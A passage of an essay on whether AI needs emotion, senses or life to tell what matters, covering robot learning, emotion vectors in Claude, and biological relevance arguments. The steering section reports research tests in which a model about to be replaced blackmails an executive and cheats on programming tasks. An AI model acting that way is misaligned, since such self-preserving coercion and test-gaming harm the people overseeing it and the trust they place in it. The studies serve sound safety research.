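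Learning from text is very inefficient, though. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A child, who can also see, touch and smell flowers, learns what a flower is from far fewer words. This inefficiency supports the mildest version of step 3.

### Cameras, fingertips and robot bodies

Many AI systems now have sensors, but these do not automatically ground the systems' words. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people ever see, hear and do. A network that learned to predict these recordings would connect words to sensations in great detail. Like a language model, it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world, though with much more information about that contact.

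They make a similar point about SayCan, a 2022 robot that used a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps. They argue that the robot's body did not ground the model's words, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the model. By contrast, they accept that a simulated agent built by Felix Hill and colleagues had grounded words. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, was told its name ("This is a dax"), and was then rewarded for picking up the right object when asked.

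Newer robots do learn from the results of their actions. Many use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that first learns from human demonstrations, then practises on real robots while people step in to correct it. A value function estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which helps the model distinguish good movements from bad ones. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled how much work the robots did in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

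Touch helps robots when a camera can't see enough. When a robot pushes a peg into a tight hole, for example, its fingers often hide the point of contact. *VTLA* (2025), by Chaofan Zhang and colleagues, added signals from touch sensors to images and instructions, and reported success rates above 90% on peg shapes the model had not trained on. In January 2026 the company Figure showed a video of a humanoid robot, with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, emptying and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human control. The video shows one successful run, not how often the robot fails.

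Independent comparisons have been less encouraging. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested systems on 50 household chores in a realistic simulation and gave partial credit for unfinished ones. Entrants could train on 10,000 human demonstrations. The winning system scored 26%. A language model could describe many of these chores well, such as tidying a room.

These robots have bodies and register sights and touches, so their clumsiness can't come simply from lacking a body or senses, which complicates step 4. A more likely cause is a lack of experience, since nobody has a record of human movement comparable in size to the text on the internet. People also have far denser sensors, with thousands of nerve endings in each hand, and years of practice using them before they first load a dishwasher.

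## Emotion-like states inside language models

Step 4 of the argument also holds that machines lack affect. A chatbot's writing can't settle this, because a program trained on millions of novels and letters can produce "I'm so worried about you" whether or not it has affect. But researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's leading models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they concluded that the model has functional emotions.

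### Finding an emotion in a list of numbers

The researchers looked for the part of the model's list of numbers for each word that corresponds to an emotion. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, on 100 topics such as a delayed flight or a letter hidden in a used book. They banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey fear through what the character did, thought and sensed.

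They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity, and averaged it over all the stories for one emotion. Much of this average has nothing to do with the emotion, because all the stories are short pieces of English fiction. Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes the common part, and what remains is the emotion vector. With only three emotions and two numbers instead of thousands, the calculation might look like this:

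| Stories about | Average activity | After subtracting the overall average, (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | (6, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Joy | (6, −2) | (1, −3) |
| Sadness | (3, 1) | (−2, 0) |

To measure how active a vector is in new text, researchers can multiply each of its entries by the corresponding entry of the activity the text produces, then add up the results. A passage that produces the activity (5, 5) scores 5 + 15 = 20 for fear and 5 − 15 = −10 for joy. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed from each vector the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues, in case the vectors had picked up something irrelevant.

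A vector that is active when the model behaves in a certain way might have no influence on that behaviour. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity while it processes text. For example, if the fear vector is (1, 3), adding half of it to an activity of (5, 1) gives (5.5, 2.5), and the later layers then use the altered numbers. If the behaviour changes, the vector can affect it.

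Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method could extract vectors for many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness. Nobody would conclude from a hunger vector that the model was hungry. Likewise, a fear vector shows only that the model represents the concept of fear. The case for functional emotions depends on what the vector does.

### A dangerous dose

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, describes a test in which a user tells the model that he has taken a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, for his back. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number in the message changes, so the "afraid" vector can't simply be responding to frightening vocabulary.

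In another version, the user says he feels great, his pain has gone, and he wants help getting more pills. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. In the early layers, the two prompts produced no clear difference in emotion. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user expressed no fear.

This is a small example of understanding a situation, since the model has to combine the dose with the request to tell that the cheerful message describes an emergency. But the order of events fits Madeleine Ransom's objection that something else must recognise the context before an emotion can respond to it. The model seems to work out over many layers that the dose is dangerous, and the fear vector reflects the result. The test doesn't show that the vector helped the model notice the danger.

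### What steering changes

The researchers next asked whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

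Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another activity would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated most with preference also shifted it most.

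So the vectors can change the model's preferences, at least in the sense of which option it picks. But the added vector was large, at half the size of the model's typical activations. It may have changed how the model interpreted an activity, making formatting tables seem delightful, rather than how much weight the model gave to delight.

Steering also affected misconduct in simulated tests. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers a compromising secret about the executive in charge. In another, it gets a programming task that it can complete only by cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector made both blackmail and cheating much more common, while adding "calm" made them rarer. Even at a fairly low strength, "desperate" raised the blackmail rate in one scenario from 22% to 72%. The blackmail tests used an early version of the model, and Anthropic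 reports that the released version rarely behaves this way.

Valence alone doesn't explain these results, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot led the model to reveal the secret to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Desperation sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained calm and methodical, with no trace of emotion.

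Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors belong to the machinery that a model develops for predicting characters in text, and that the assistant is one of those characters. They therefore largely accept the objection that the model is only writing what a desperate character would do, having learned from fiction how such people behave. They reply that the model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever changes the character also changes what the model does. For example, a model with access to email could send a real threat while playing the character.

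### Whose emotion, and for how long

The researchers do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state that belongs to the assistant. The vectors track whichever emotion is most useful for predicting the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad even while reading a cheerful sentence a minute later. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and may return to tracking the assistant's when the story ends.

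To look for a more lasting state, the team trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. The classifier identified the emotion far more often than chance. But on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting state might exist in a form their methods can't detect.

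A few episodes seem to concern the assistant's own situation. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as the model wrote that it had already used 501,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and still had tasks to finish. This was at least a response to a shortage of something the system needed for its work. But the text described the shortage, and a story about someone else running out of money would presumably activate the same vector.

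### Goldenberg and Gross's reply

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford (2026) argue that the term "functional emotions" is too strong. They base their objection on what emotions do, not on whether Claude has a body or consciousness. In their view, emotions have two core functions: they help to interpret a situation, and they then reorganise how the whole system responds to it. In a frightened person, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, memory favours whatever is alarming, and the motivation to escape takes over. These changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour, and Goldenberg and Gross consider them part of the fear rather than consequences of it.

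They find partial evidence for interpretation, since the model evaluates what a conversation means emotionally, somewhat as appraisal theory describes. But they are suspicious of how consistent the vectors are. In people, the same event can cause fear, excitement or nothing, and brain-imaging studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each emotion. A fixed vector for fear seems to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than an episode of fear.

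This criticism is only partly fair. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the method would produce a single direction for fear even if the model's activity varied a lot from one story to the next. A model can also have a stable representation of an emotion while being flexible about when it applies. In another test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes that their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes plans for an anniversary party. The sentence about the party is the same in both versions, but just before the model replies, the "happy" vector is much more active when the marriage has been going well.

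Goldenberg and Gross find much less evidence that emotion vectors reorganise the model's processing. The Anthropic study measured what the model wrote and chose, and they think this leaves out how emotion affects the processing behind those outputs. They argue that reorganisation is missing because each pass through the network is "computationally fixed in its structure". They think an emotion vector influences the output just as any other feature of the text would.

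### Can a fixed computation be reorganised?

A language model's fixed structure does not by itself rule out reorganisation of how it processes information. A standard model runs the same layers in the same order for every word, using numbers set during training. But attention calculates from the text how much each word draws on the others, so the route information takes through those layers can change. A frightened person's brain also keeps most of its wiring during the fright, while the signals passing through it change.

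An earlier state in a language model can have a lasting effect. As the model processes a conversation, it stores keys and values for every word so far, which it can use when processing later words. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which assesses whether AI systems might be conscious, argues that these allow a model to maintain an emotional trajectory across a conversation, although the mechanism works very differently from the feedback loops in a brain.

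In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) told a model that it was visiting two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and had it write a few sentences about each visit. They steered the model with a positive or negative vector during its visits to one of the zones. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The model tended to choose the steered zone if the vector had been positive and avoid it if the vector had been negative.

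That could have happened because steering made the descriptions sound nicer or nastier. So in another version the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through it again, steering only while it processed the passages about one zone. The text was now identical under positive and negative steering, and only the stored keys and values differed. The model's choices still shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

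This counts against Goldenberg and Gross's picture of a system whose emotional states have no effect beyond shifting the next word. But the model seems to have stored something closer to "Zone K7 is bad" than to "I felt bad in Zone K7". The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, and the model's predictions about what a third person would choose also shifted, so the result doesn't show that the model remembered being happy or unhappy.

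A stored tag that marks an option as good or bad and influences a choice without appearing in words closely resembles what Damasio called a somatic marker, except that it involves no body. In this experiment, though, the researchers supplied the tag rather than deriving it from the model's own gains and losses. The tag also lasts only as long as the conversation. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes a program that gets around this limit by saving an emotion vector and adding it back when a similar context comes up later.

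Berg and Kaiser also traced when the effect appears in one of the models, OLMo-2-32B. It was nearly absent before the model was trained as an assistant, and it emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Berg and Kaiser gave this model tools to control its own steering, it regularly removed negative steering, and did so more often at higher doses. It removed random vectors significantly less often. It did not tend to add positive steering, so it wasn't simply maximising positive states.

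None of this establishes the particular changes that Goldenberg and Gross describe. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on attention. It found that a model writing its replies gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per word as the other words. But emotional words could draw attention because they are informative. To show something like fear, researchers would have to steer a model with the fear vector and find that its attention moved towards possible dangers and away from everything else.

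Researchers could also test speed by counting how many words a model writes under steering before it reaches a decision. A model uses the same number of layers for every word, but one that reasons in writing can write ten words or ten thousand first. A better test would use an agent that is working on a spreadsheet when a fire alarm appears in its incoming messages. If the fear vector made the agent stop working on the spreadsheet, and removing the vector made it continue, the vector would be acting as one of Herbert Simon's interrupts.

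Goldenberg and Gross list changes in the type and likelihood of responses among the evidence that would persuade them. A model's shift from accepting that a programming task is impossible to cheating on it arguably already qualifies. Their remaining objection is that steering with almost any concept changes what a model does. To answer this, researchers have to compare emotion vectors with other vectors of the same size, as Berg and Kaiser did.

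### The same vectors in other models

Other groups have looked for emotion vectors in open-weight models. They had reason to expect to find them, because in 2025 Reichman and colleagues had found a simple emotional structure that held across several languages and model families.

In the closest replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write another 205,200 stories and ran them through Google's Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models and far fewer stories. All three studies checked whether the main differences between the vectors match people's ratings of each emotion's valence and arousal.

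| Model | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41, depending on the stories |
| Apertus-8B | up to 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45, depending on the stories |

Valence therefore replicates well. The evidence for arousal is weaker than it looks in the table, because arousal appeared in Gemma 2 only in the later layers and only with the full list of 171 emotions. Hollowell does not count it as replicated. His version of Gemma had not been trained as an assistant, so the structure must come from learning to predict text.

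A language model starts with a fixed list of numbers for each word, before it takes any context into account. Hollowell found that these lists alone gave a correlation of 0.48 with valence, so a good part of the arrangement of emotions may reflect which words appear in similar sentences. This doesn't explain the Tylenol result, where the words barely changed, but it means that a human-like arrangement of vectors is weak evidence of human-like emotion.

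Neither replication used steering, so they confirm that the vectors exist but not what they do. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in every model tested, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters (the numbers set in training), which is tiny by current standards. Steering also made some models produce Chinese text or emoji, so the vectors evidently influence more than emotion.

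However, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found that two small Qwen models relied little on their emotion directions when judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing those directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points more in one model, and 1.1 in the other, than removing an equally large random part of the models' activity. On film reviews the extra loss was under one point in both, too little to be statistically reliable. The task is easy, and a model may have several ways of telling a happy tweet from an angry one, so the result is weak evidence about blackmail or preferences in Claude. But it is a reason not to assume that a model uses emotional information just because researchers can find it there.

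### How much of step 4 is left

More than twenty years before these studies, Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, complained that AI researchers were too quick to call a program's states "sad" or "afraid". A robot could have a state called "disappointment" that leads to another called "sadness", but if these were just two settings of a simple machine, neither would resemble the human emotion. He asked researchers to explain what kind of state they had built and why it deserved the name. He thought the best hope was to define emotions by their functional role, in terms general enough to cover creatures and machines with very different designs.

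The Anthropic study does much better by this standard than the programs Scheutz had in mind. Nobody wrote "desperate" into Claude's code, and the researchers tested what the vector responds to and what it causes. The label still comes from the stories used to find the vector, so it is a good name for a concept, but it is too early to use it for a state of the model. Scheutz also distinguished having emotions from having feelings, and he thought a system must represent and monitor itself to have feelings.

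Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, raises a similar difficulty about valence. He argues that the experiments so far don't distinguish a pleasant or unpleasant state from alternatives such as a preference, a judgement that something is good, or role-play. A person may judge that visiting a sick uncle was a better way to spend the afternoon than watching a film, and choose to do it again, without having found it more pleasant. One study he examines, by Ren and colleagues, showed models pairs of conversations as if they had taken part in them and asked which had made them happier. The answers were fairly coherent, especially in larger models, but they could still reflect what the models had learned about which conversations people would enjoy.

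He also discusses a study by Han and colleagues that comes closer to how researchers identify affect in animals. They trained a small model to move through a maze of emoji tiles, some carrying rewards and others penalties. According to Berg and Kaiser, the internal activity associated with reward and punishment aligned with the vectors for positive and negative emotions, although nothing in the maze was emotional, and this activity influenced behaviour such as turning back. If affective states are those that rewards and punishers bring about, as Paul and Mendl propose for animals, this activity is a reasonable candidate.

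Step 4 is probably false if affect means any state that registers how good or bad a situation is and shifts choices accordingly, because some current language models have such states. Step 4 is more plausible on Goldenberg and Gross's definition, because nobody has shown a sustained change in a model's attention, speed and motivation all at once. It is also hard to say whose state an emotion vector is when a model uses the same one for the user, the assistant and a character in a story. If affect has to be felt, these experiments neither support nor undermine step 4.

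A defender of the larger argument can protect step 4 by choosing a demanding definition of emotion, but then has to use the same definition in step 3. Step 3 would then be the claim that nothing can tell what matters as well as people do unless emotion narrows its attention and speeds up its decisions. This is harder to believe than the original claim, because people may need their attention narrowed only because they can attend to so little at once, while a language model can compare every word of a long report with every other.

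## The argument that only living things can tell what matters

The most ambitious defence of step 3 comes from biology, and emotion plays almost no part in it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that even a bacterium can tell what matters to it and that no computer program can. They call this ability relevance realisation. Their argument, which builds on *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), runs roughly like this:

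1. Algorithms work in small worlds, where someone has fixed the possible problems in advance. Living things have to act in a large world, where nobody has.
2. In a large world, what is relevant depends on having goals of one's own.
3. Such goals come from having to keep oneself alive.
4. Living things stay alive by producing themselves, and no formal model can fully capture that process.
5. So no algorithm can realise relevance.

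An algorithm here is any step-by-step procedure a computer can carry out, so the argument covers neural networks as well as programs that follow written rules.

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote about small and large worlds in 1954. Chess is a small world, because the rules fix every legal move and what counts as winning. An airline passenger who smells smoke is in a large world. She has no list of what might be happening, and the signs are few, ambiguous and possibly misleading, so she has to work out what the problem is before she can solve it.

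### A bacterium and some sugar

Many bacteria swim in short, straight runs and then tumble, which points them in a random new direction. When the sugar around them is getting more concentrated, they tumble less often. Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when they take it towards the sugar and 1 second when they take it away. Although it can't steer, one run of each kind leaves it 10 micrometres closer to the sugar.

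The sugar matters because the bacterium has to keep making itself. It gets energy and raw materials from its food and uses them to make proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell's membrane maintains those conditions by letting some substances through and keeping others out, and the membrane is made of proteins and fats that the cell has produced. Each part of this process depends on the others, and the bacterium dies if it breaks down. A candle flame also keeps itself going by drawing in fuel and air, but it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

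Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it gives the bacterium a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to go on existing. Sugar helps with that goal and a toxin threatens it, so some things are good or bad for the bacterium. The researchers don't claim that it intends anything or is aware of what it does. Natural selection built the tumbling mechanism, which can also lead the bacterium into harm, since there may be a new danger where the sugar is most concentrated.

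If a bacterium can realise relevance without emotion, then what machines lack is life rather than emotion, and step 3 needs rewriting. The example also raises a difficulty, because a short program can simulate the tumbling and reach simulated sugar just as reliably. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the sugar doesn't matter to the program. That is probably true, but if it limits what machines can achieve, the limit has to show up in what they do.

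### Does a trained network live in a small world?

Roli and colleagues use an engine block to explain why they think algorithms are stuck in small worlds. A person can use the block as a paperweight, a wine rack, the chassis of a tractor or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another. A planning program could work out that the block can crack coconuts only if it already had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig".

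They think a robot would do no better. It might bump into the block and register that it was hard and sharp, but it couldn't know that these properties were useful and the block's position was not. If the solution took several steps, the robot couldn't tell that it was making progress until it reached the end.

This is a fair description of a traditional planning program. Nobody gives a language model those three facts as rules, but its training text includes many descriptions of heavy objects with hard edges and of people cracking nuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models can explain how to build a coconut catapult. A robot that consults a language model doesn't have to begin with random moves.

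Roli and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say that a deep-learning system also has a small world, though an implicit one, because its designers choose the training set-up and the measure of success. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. He argues that the patterns these models find were already in the data, however well hidden, so the models never get beyond the world their makers gave them.

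On this reading, even a small world can hold an enormous number of possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a model can form about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 fragments, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fixing the vocabulary doesn't fix the situations it can describe. People also work with fixed materials, such as the few types of light-sensitive cell in the eye and the 26 letters used to write every English novel. If a new use for an engine block doesn't count as a discovery when a model works it out from what it has learned, many human inventions don't count either.

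Changing one's way of looking at a problem is a harder test. Roli and colleagues describe a riddle similar to this one: if 8096 = 5 and 1237 = 0, what is 6808? Anyone who treats the digits as quantities will look for a complicated formula. The answer is 6, the number of closed loops in the shapes of the digits.

A designer could give a program both ways of looking at digits and a rule for choosing between them. Jaeger and colleagues reply that this would just be one larger frame, which the designer had again fixed in advance. But a network trained on pictures and text learns both ways without anyone writing such a rule. Experiments could test whether it can switch between them when a problem requires it. These would need unfamiliar problems, such as the games without instructions in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, because a model may have memorised popular riddles.

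Roli and colleagues offer some evidence from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution in software. In a program called Avida, digital organisms compete and reproduce, and some have become predators or parasites. But such simulations tend to stop producing more complex organisms after a while, and Avida's organisms can feed only on what its programmers made edible. This failure comes from a sealed environment, whereas an AI agent that reads today's news or controls a robot with a camera receives information that no designer put there.

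### Borrowed goals

Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI agent's inputs completely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its own internal organisation. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replies that a language model has plenty of such history in the numbers it learned during training. This is right about memory, but a model doesn't use those numbers to keep itself in existence, the way a cell uses its proteins.

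Jaeger and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning programs assess the results of their actions and improve. But they deny that the programs want anything, because the target comes from outside the program, and they regard talk of "rewards" as a metaphor. Jaeger adds that a program has no reason to protect itself, because people can store, erase and reload it as often as they like without affecting how well it works.

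A living thing's goal does seem to be its own in a way that a machine's is not, but it is less clear why this should affect what a system notices. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tumbling mechanism, much as training gives a network its responses. A network trained to find tumours in scans gets its goal from people, yet that goal determines which shadows matter, just as hunger determines which smells matter to an animal.

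Survival is also a poor guide to much of what people find relevant. It doesn't help a mathematician spot a suspicious line in a proof, or a teacher notice that a pupil has gone unusually quiet. Jaeger and colleagues concede in a note that nobody fully understands how the norm of staying alive connects with other norms. This gap is serious because most of the work people would want from a superintelligence has little to do with its own survival. Perhaps culture and education can turn a concern for survival into an interest in prime numbers. If so, it is hard to rule out that training could produce a useful version of that interest without starting from survival.

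Whoever sets a machine's borrowed goals, including LeCun's built-in costs, may leave out something that matters, such as the cat. An organism has a standard that applies even in situations nobody foresaw, which is whether it is staying alive. But this standard covers only what matters to the organism itself. In a machine that works for people, a strong drive to survive could interfere with that work.

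### What follows if nobody can formalise life

The idea that no formal model can fully describe self-production comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He used category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the relations between them, to argue that the organisation of a living thing "has no largest model". Any formal model leaves out something the organism can do, and a model extended to include it will leave out something else. Jaeger and colleagues compare this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

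Rosen's argument is controversial. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues simulated his model of an organism in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computer program. Jaeger and colleagues reply that although a program can refer to itself, the parts of a cell physically build one another, and none of them could start without the rest. A blog review also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that they define computation too narrowly and suggests that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it can do more than any ordinary computer. The review still counts life as computation, but it concedes Jaeger and colleagues' point about the ordinary computers that AI runs on.

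Even if Rosen was right, machines might be no worse than living things at finding what matters. A route planner may find a faster way to the airport than a taxi driver does, without modelling how the driver remembers streets. Showing that machines face a limit would require a task that depends on what the formal model leaves out. Such a task is harder to find if, as Roli and colleagues accept, algorithms may model "some (maybe even most)" of what a living system does. They add that number theory still works for most problems after Gödel, since the statements it can't handle rarely come up in practice.

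They also consider the objection that a good enough imitation of an organism might be impossible to tell from a real one. They answer that their account explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to prefer their account as biology, but the answer doesn't identify anything the imitation would fail to do.

Jaeger grants that algorithms can beat people at chess, complicated scheduling and long proofs, but he thinks they can't compete at choosing their own goals, using common sense, handling vague or misleading information, or changing their frame of reference. Parts of this list already look doubtful. He wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, but language models can explain puns. Their poor scores for recognising hidden emotions fit his view better, though those scores don't rule out an algorithm that could do well.

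People often confuse the claim that a computer could model a process with the claim that the process is itself a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) separate the two in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, using the example of the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Engineers can model this with equations, but most people would agree that the governor isn't calculating anything. So even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that living things don't work by computation, computers might still match what living things do.

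Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also point out that nobody has proved that any process in nature is beyond computation. The existing proofs of uncomputability are about mathematical models, and all rely on something infinite, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in the physical world. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands don't conclude that the mind is computable, and they want researchers to examine the alternatives seriously.

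Their example offers some support for the mildest version of step 3. They cite work showing that a governor running an algorithm would perform much worse than the mechanical one, which responds directly to the engine's speed. A living body's physical design may likewise give it, with little effort, some of what a program has to calculate.

### A machine with something to lose

Jaeger holds that living matter differs from other matter in how it is organised, not in what it is made of. This leaves room for artificial life, and he predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues are similarly open to robots built from living cells, and direct their argument only at algorithms on digital computers.

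According to this argument, an ordinary robot body would not be enough, because engineers supply its sensors and motors, whereas a cell makes its own equivalents. The soft, easily damaged robots that Man and Damasio proposed would not meet this standard, nor would programs that learn to keep simulated bodily variables in balance. Jaeger thinks that a machine would have to make its own hardware to suit its own goals. Engineers would need a design from which such goals could arise, a form of computing without a strict division between hardware and software, and much more adaptable materials. He regards chips that imitate nerve cells as a tiny first step.

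*Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives a philosophical reason to think that an artificial system could qualify. Autopoietic enactivism is the view that minds grow out of self-production. Many philosophers treat it as a rival of functionalism, which holds that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. Gonçalves argues that autopoietic enactivism is a kind of functionalism based in biology, and that it can be reconciled with the idea that minds compute. If he is right, a machine with the right organisation would probably have what Jaeger and colleagues are looking for.

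The demand for self-production may also be too strict. A delivery robot that will stop working unless it finds a charging point has something to lose, even if it can't make itself a new wheel. It would have a reason to pay attention to its battery, the distance to the charger and the steepness of the road. Nobody has shown that it would judge these things better if it also made its own parts. Building a self-producing machine could also be dangerous. Roli and colleagues warn that a machine that really chose its own goals would not share people's interests and might be impossible to control.

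### What feeling might add

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms are more interested in feeling itself, which the bacterium in this argument doesn't need. Both think that feeling originates in the regulation of the body.

In his book *Being You* (2021), Seth starts, like Deane, from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations. It predicts a cup's shape and position because the person may want to pick it up, but it predicts the state of the body mainly to keep it within the limits it needs to survive. A frightened passenger therefore experiences how well or badly things are going for her, rather than experiencing her blood pressure as a shape or a number. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, partly because a brain, like Jaeger's cell, has no clean division between software and hardware.

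Seth's account would explain why computers feel nothing, but it gives little support to step 3. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and thinks a machine could be highly intelligent without experiencing anything.

In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), Solms traces feeling to the upper brainstem, partly because small injuries there can abolish consciousness, while children born with almost no cortex still seem to show pleasure and distress. He argues that animals have several needs and can't meet one by satisfying another, since no amount of sleep makes up for a lack of water. Reflexes meet many of these needs, and people normally breathe without noticing. But when air runs short, the need for it becomes a feeling that takes priority over other concerns. The feeling gets better or worse as the person tries different ways to get air, so it can guide her even in a situation that neither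 evolution nor experience has prepared her for.

A functionalist can accept nearly all of this and still hold that any state with the complete role of air hunger is air hunger. On this view, a machine would have air hunger if it had a state that interrupted its other activities when a vital supply ran short, outranked its other needs and registered whether each attempted solution was working. Solms also thinks machines could have feelings, and his book describes how researchers might try to build one that does.

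If feeling adds nothing to what the underlying process does, a machine that does the same work will be just as capable whether or not it feels. Anyone who thinks that a lack of feeling limits machines therefore has to hold that feeling does add something, and should name a task that a system does worse without it, even with the same information, memory and goals.

Solms's theory suggests that balancing competing needs in an unfamiliar situation requires feeling. Ranking needs doesn't seem to require it, since Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines several needs into one number. Ranking them is harder when nothing the system has learned applies. A robot might, for example, be damaged, overheating and short of power in a building it has never entered. If it copes as well as an animal would, it either has feelings or can manage without them, and in both cases its abilities are no lower than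 the animal's. If it fails, researchers would still have to show that it failed because it lacked feeling rather than, say, experience or better sensors.

In a condition called blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, but usually only when someone asks them to guess. Awareness may therefore also help people act without a prompt, as an office assistant would have to do if it came across news of Alfonso's supervisor in an email about parking. But the injury also destroys a lot of visual information, so blindsight can't show that awareness itself makes the difference.

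Jaeger and colleagues end their paper by discussing care, which they think no algorithm can have. They draw on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who holds that genuine care involves committing oneself to a view of the world and standing up for it, sometimes at great personal sacrifice. This comes close to describing a task that a machine could be tested on. Researchers could measure whether a medical chatbot withdraws a correct warning as soon as the patient objects, a failure to which a model trained to please people may be prone. But a chatbot that kept to its warnings when they were right and dropped them when they were wrong would pass the test, whether or not it cared about the patient.

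## Whether missing emotion and sensation would stop superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a lack of affect could prevent it only by making a machine worse at something. Some researchers expect it to do so. Others see affect as an aid that would speed up progress, and a third group thinks high intelligence doesn't depend on it.

### Three positions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought affect was necessary. In a 1986 line quoted by Li and colleagues, he asked "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotion". He later described emotions as different ways of thinking, each suited to certain problems. A program that switched between ways of thinking would meet his requirement without feeling anything, and it would also have the "emotion-like mechanisms" that Picard called for in 1997. If Minsky and Picard are right, superintelligence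 will need such mechanisms, whether engineers build them or training produces them. Jaeger and colleagues' view is much more demanding, since they think no algorithm can tell what matters.

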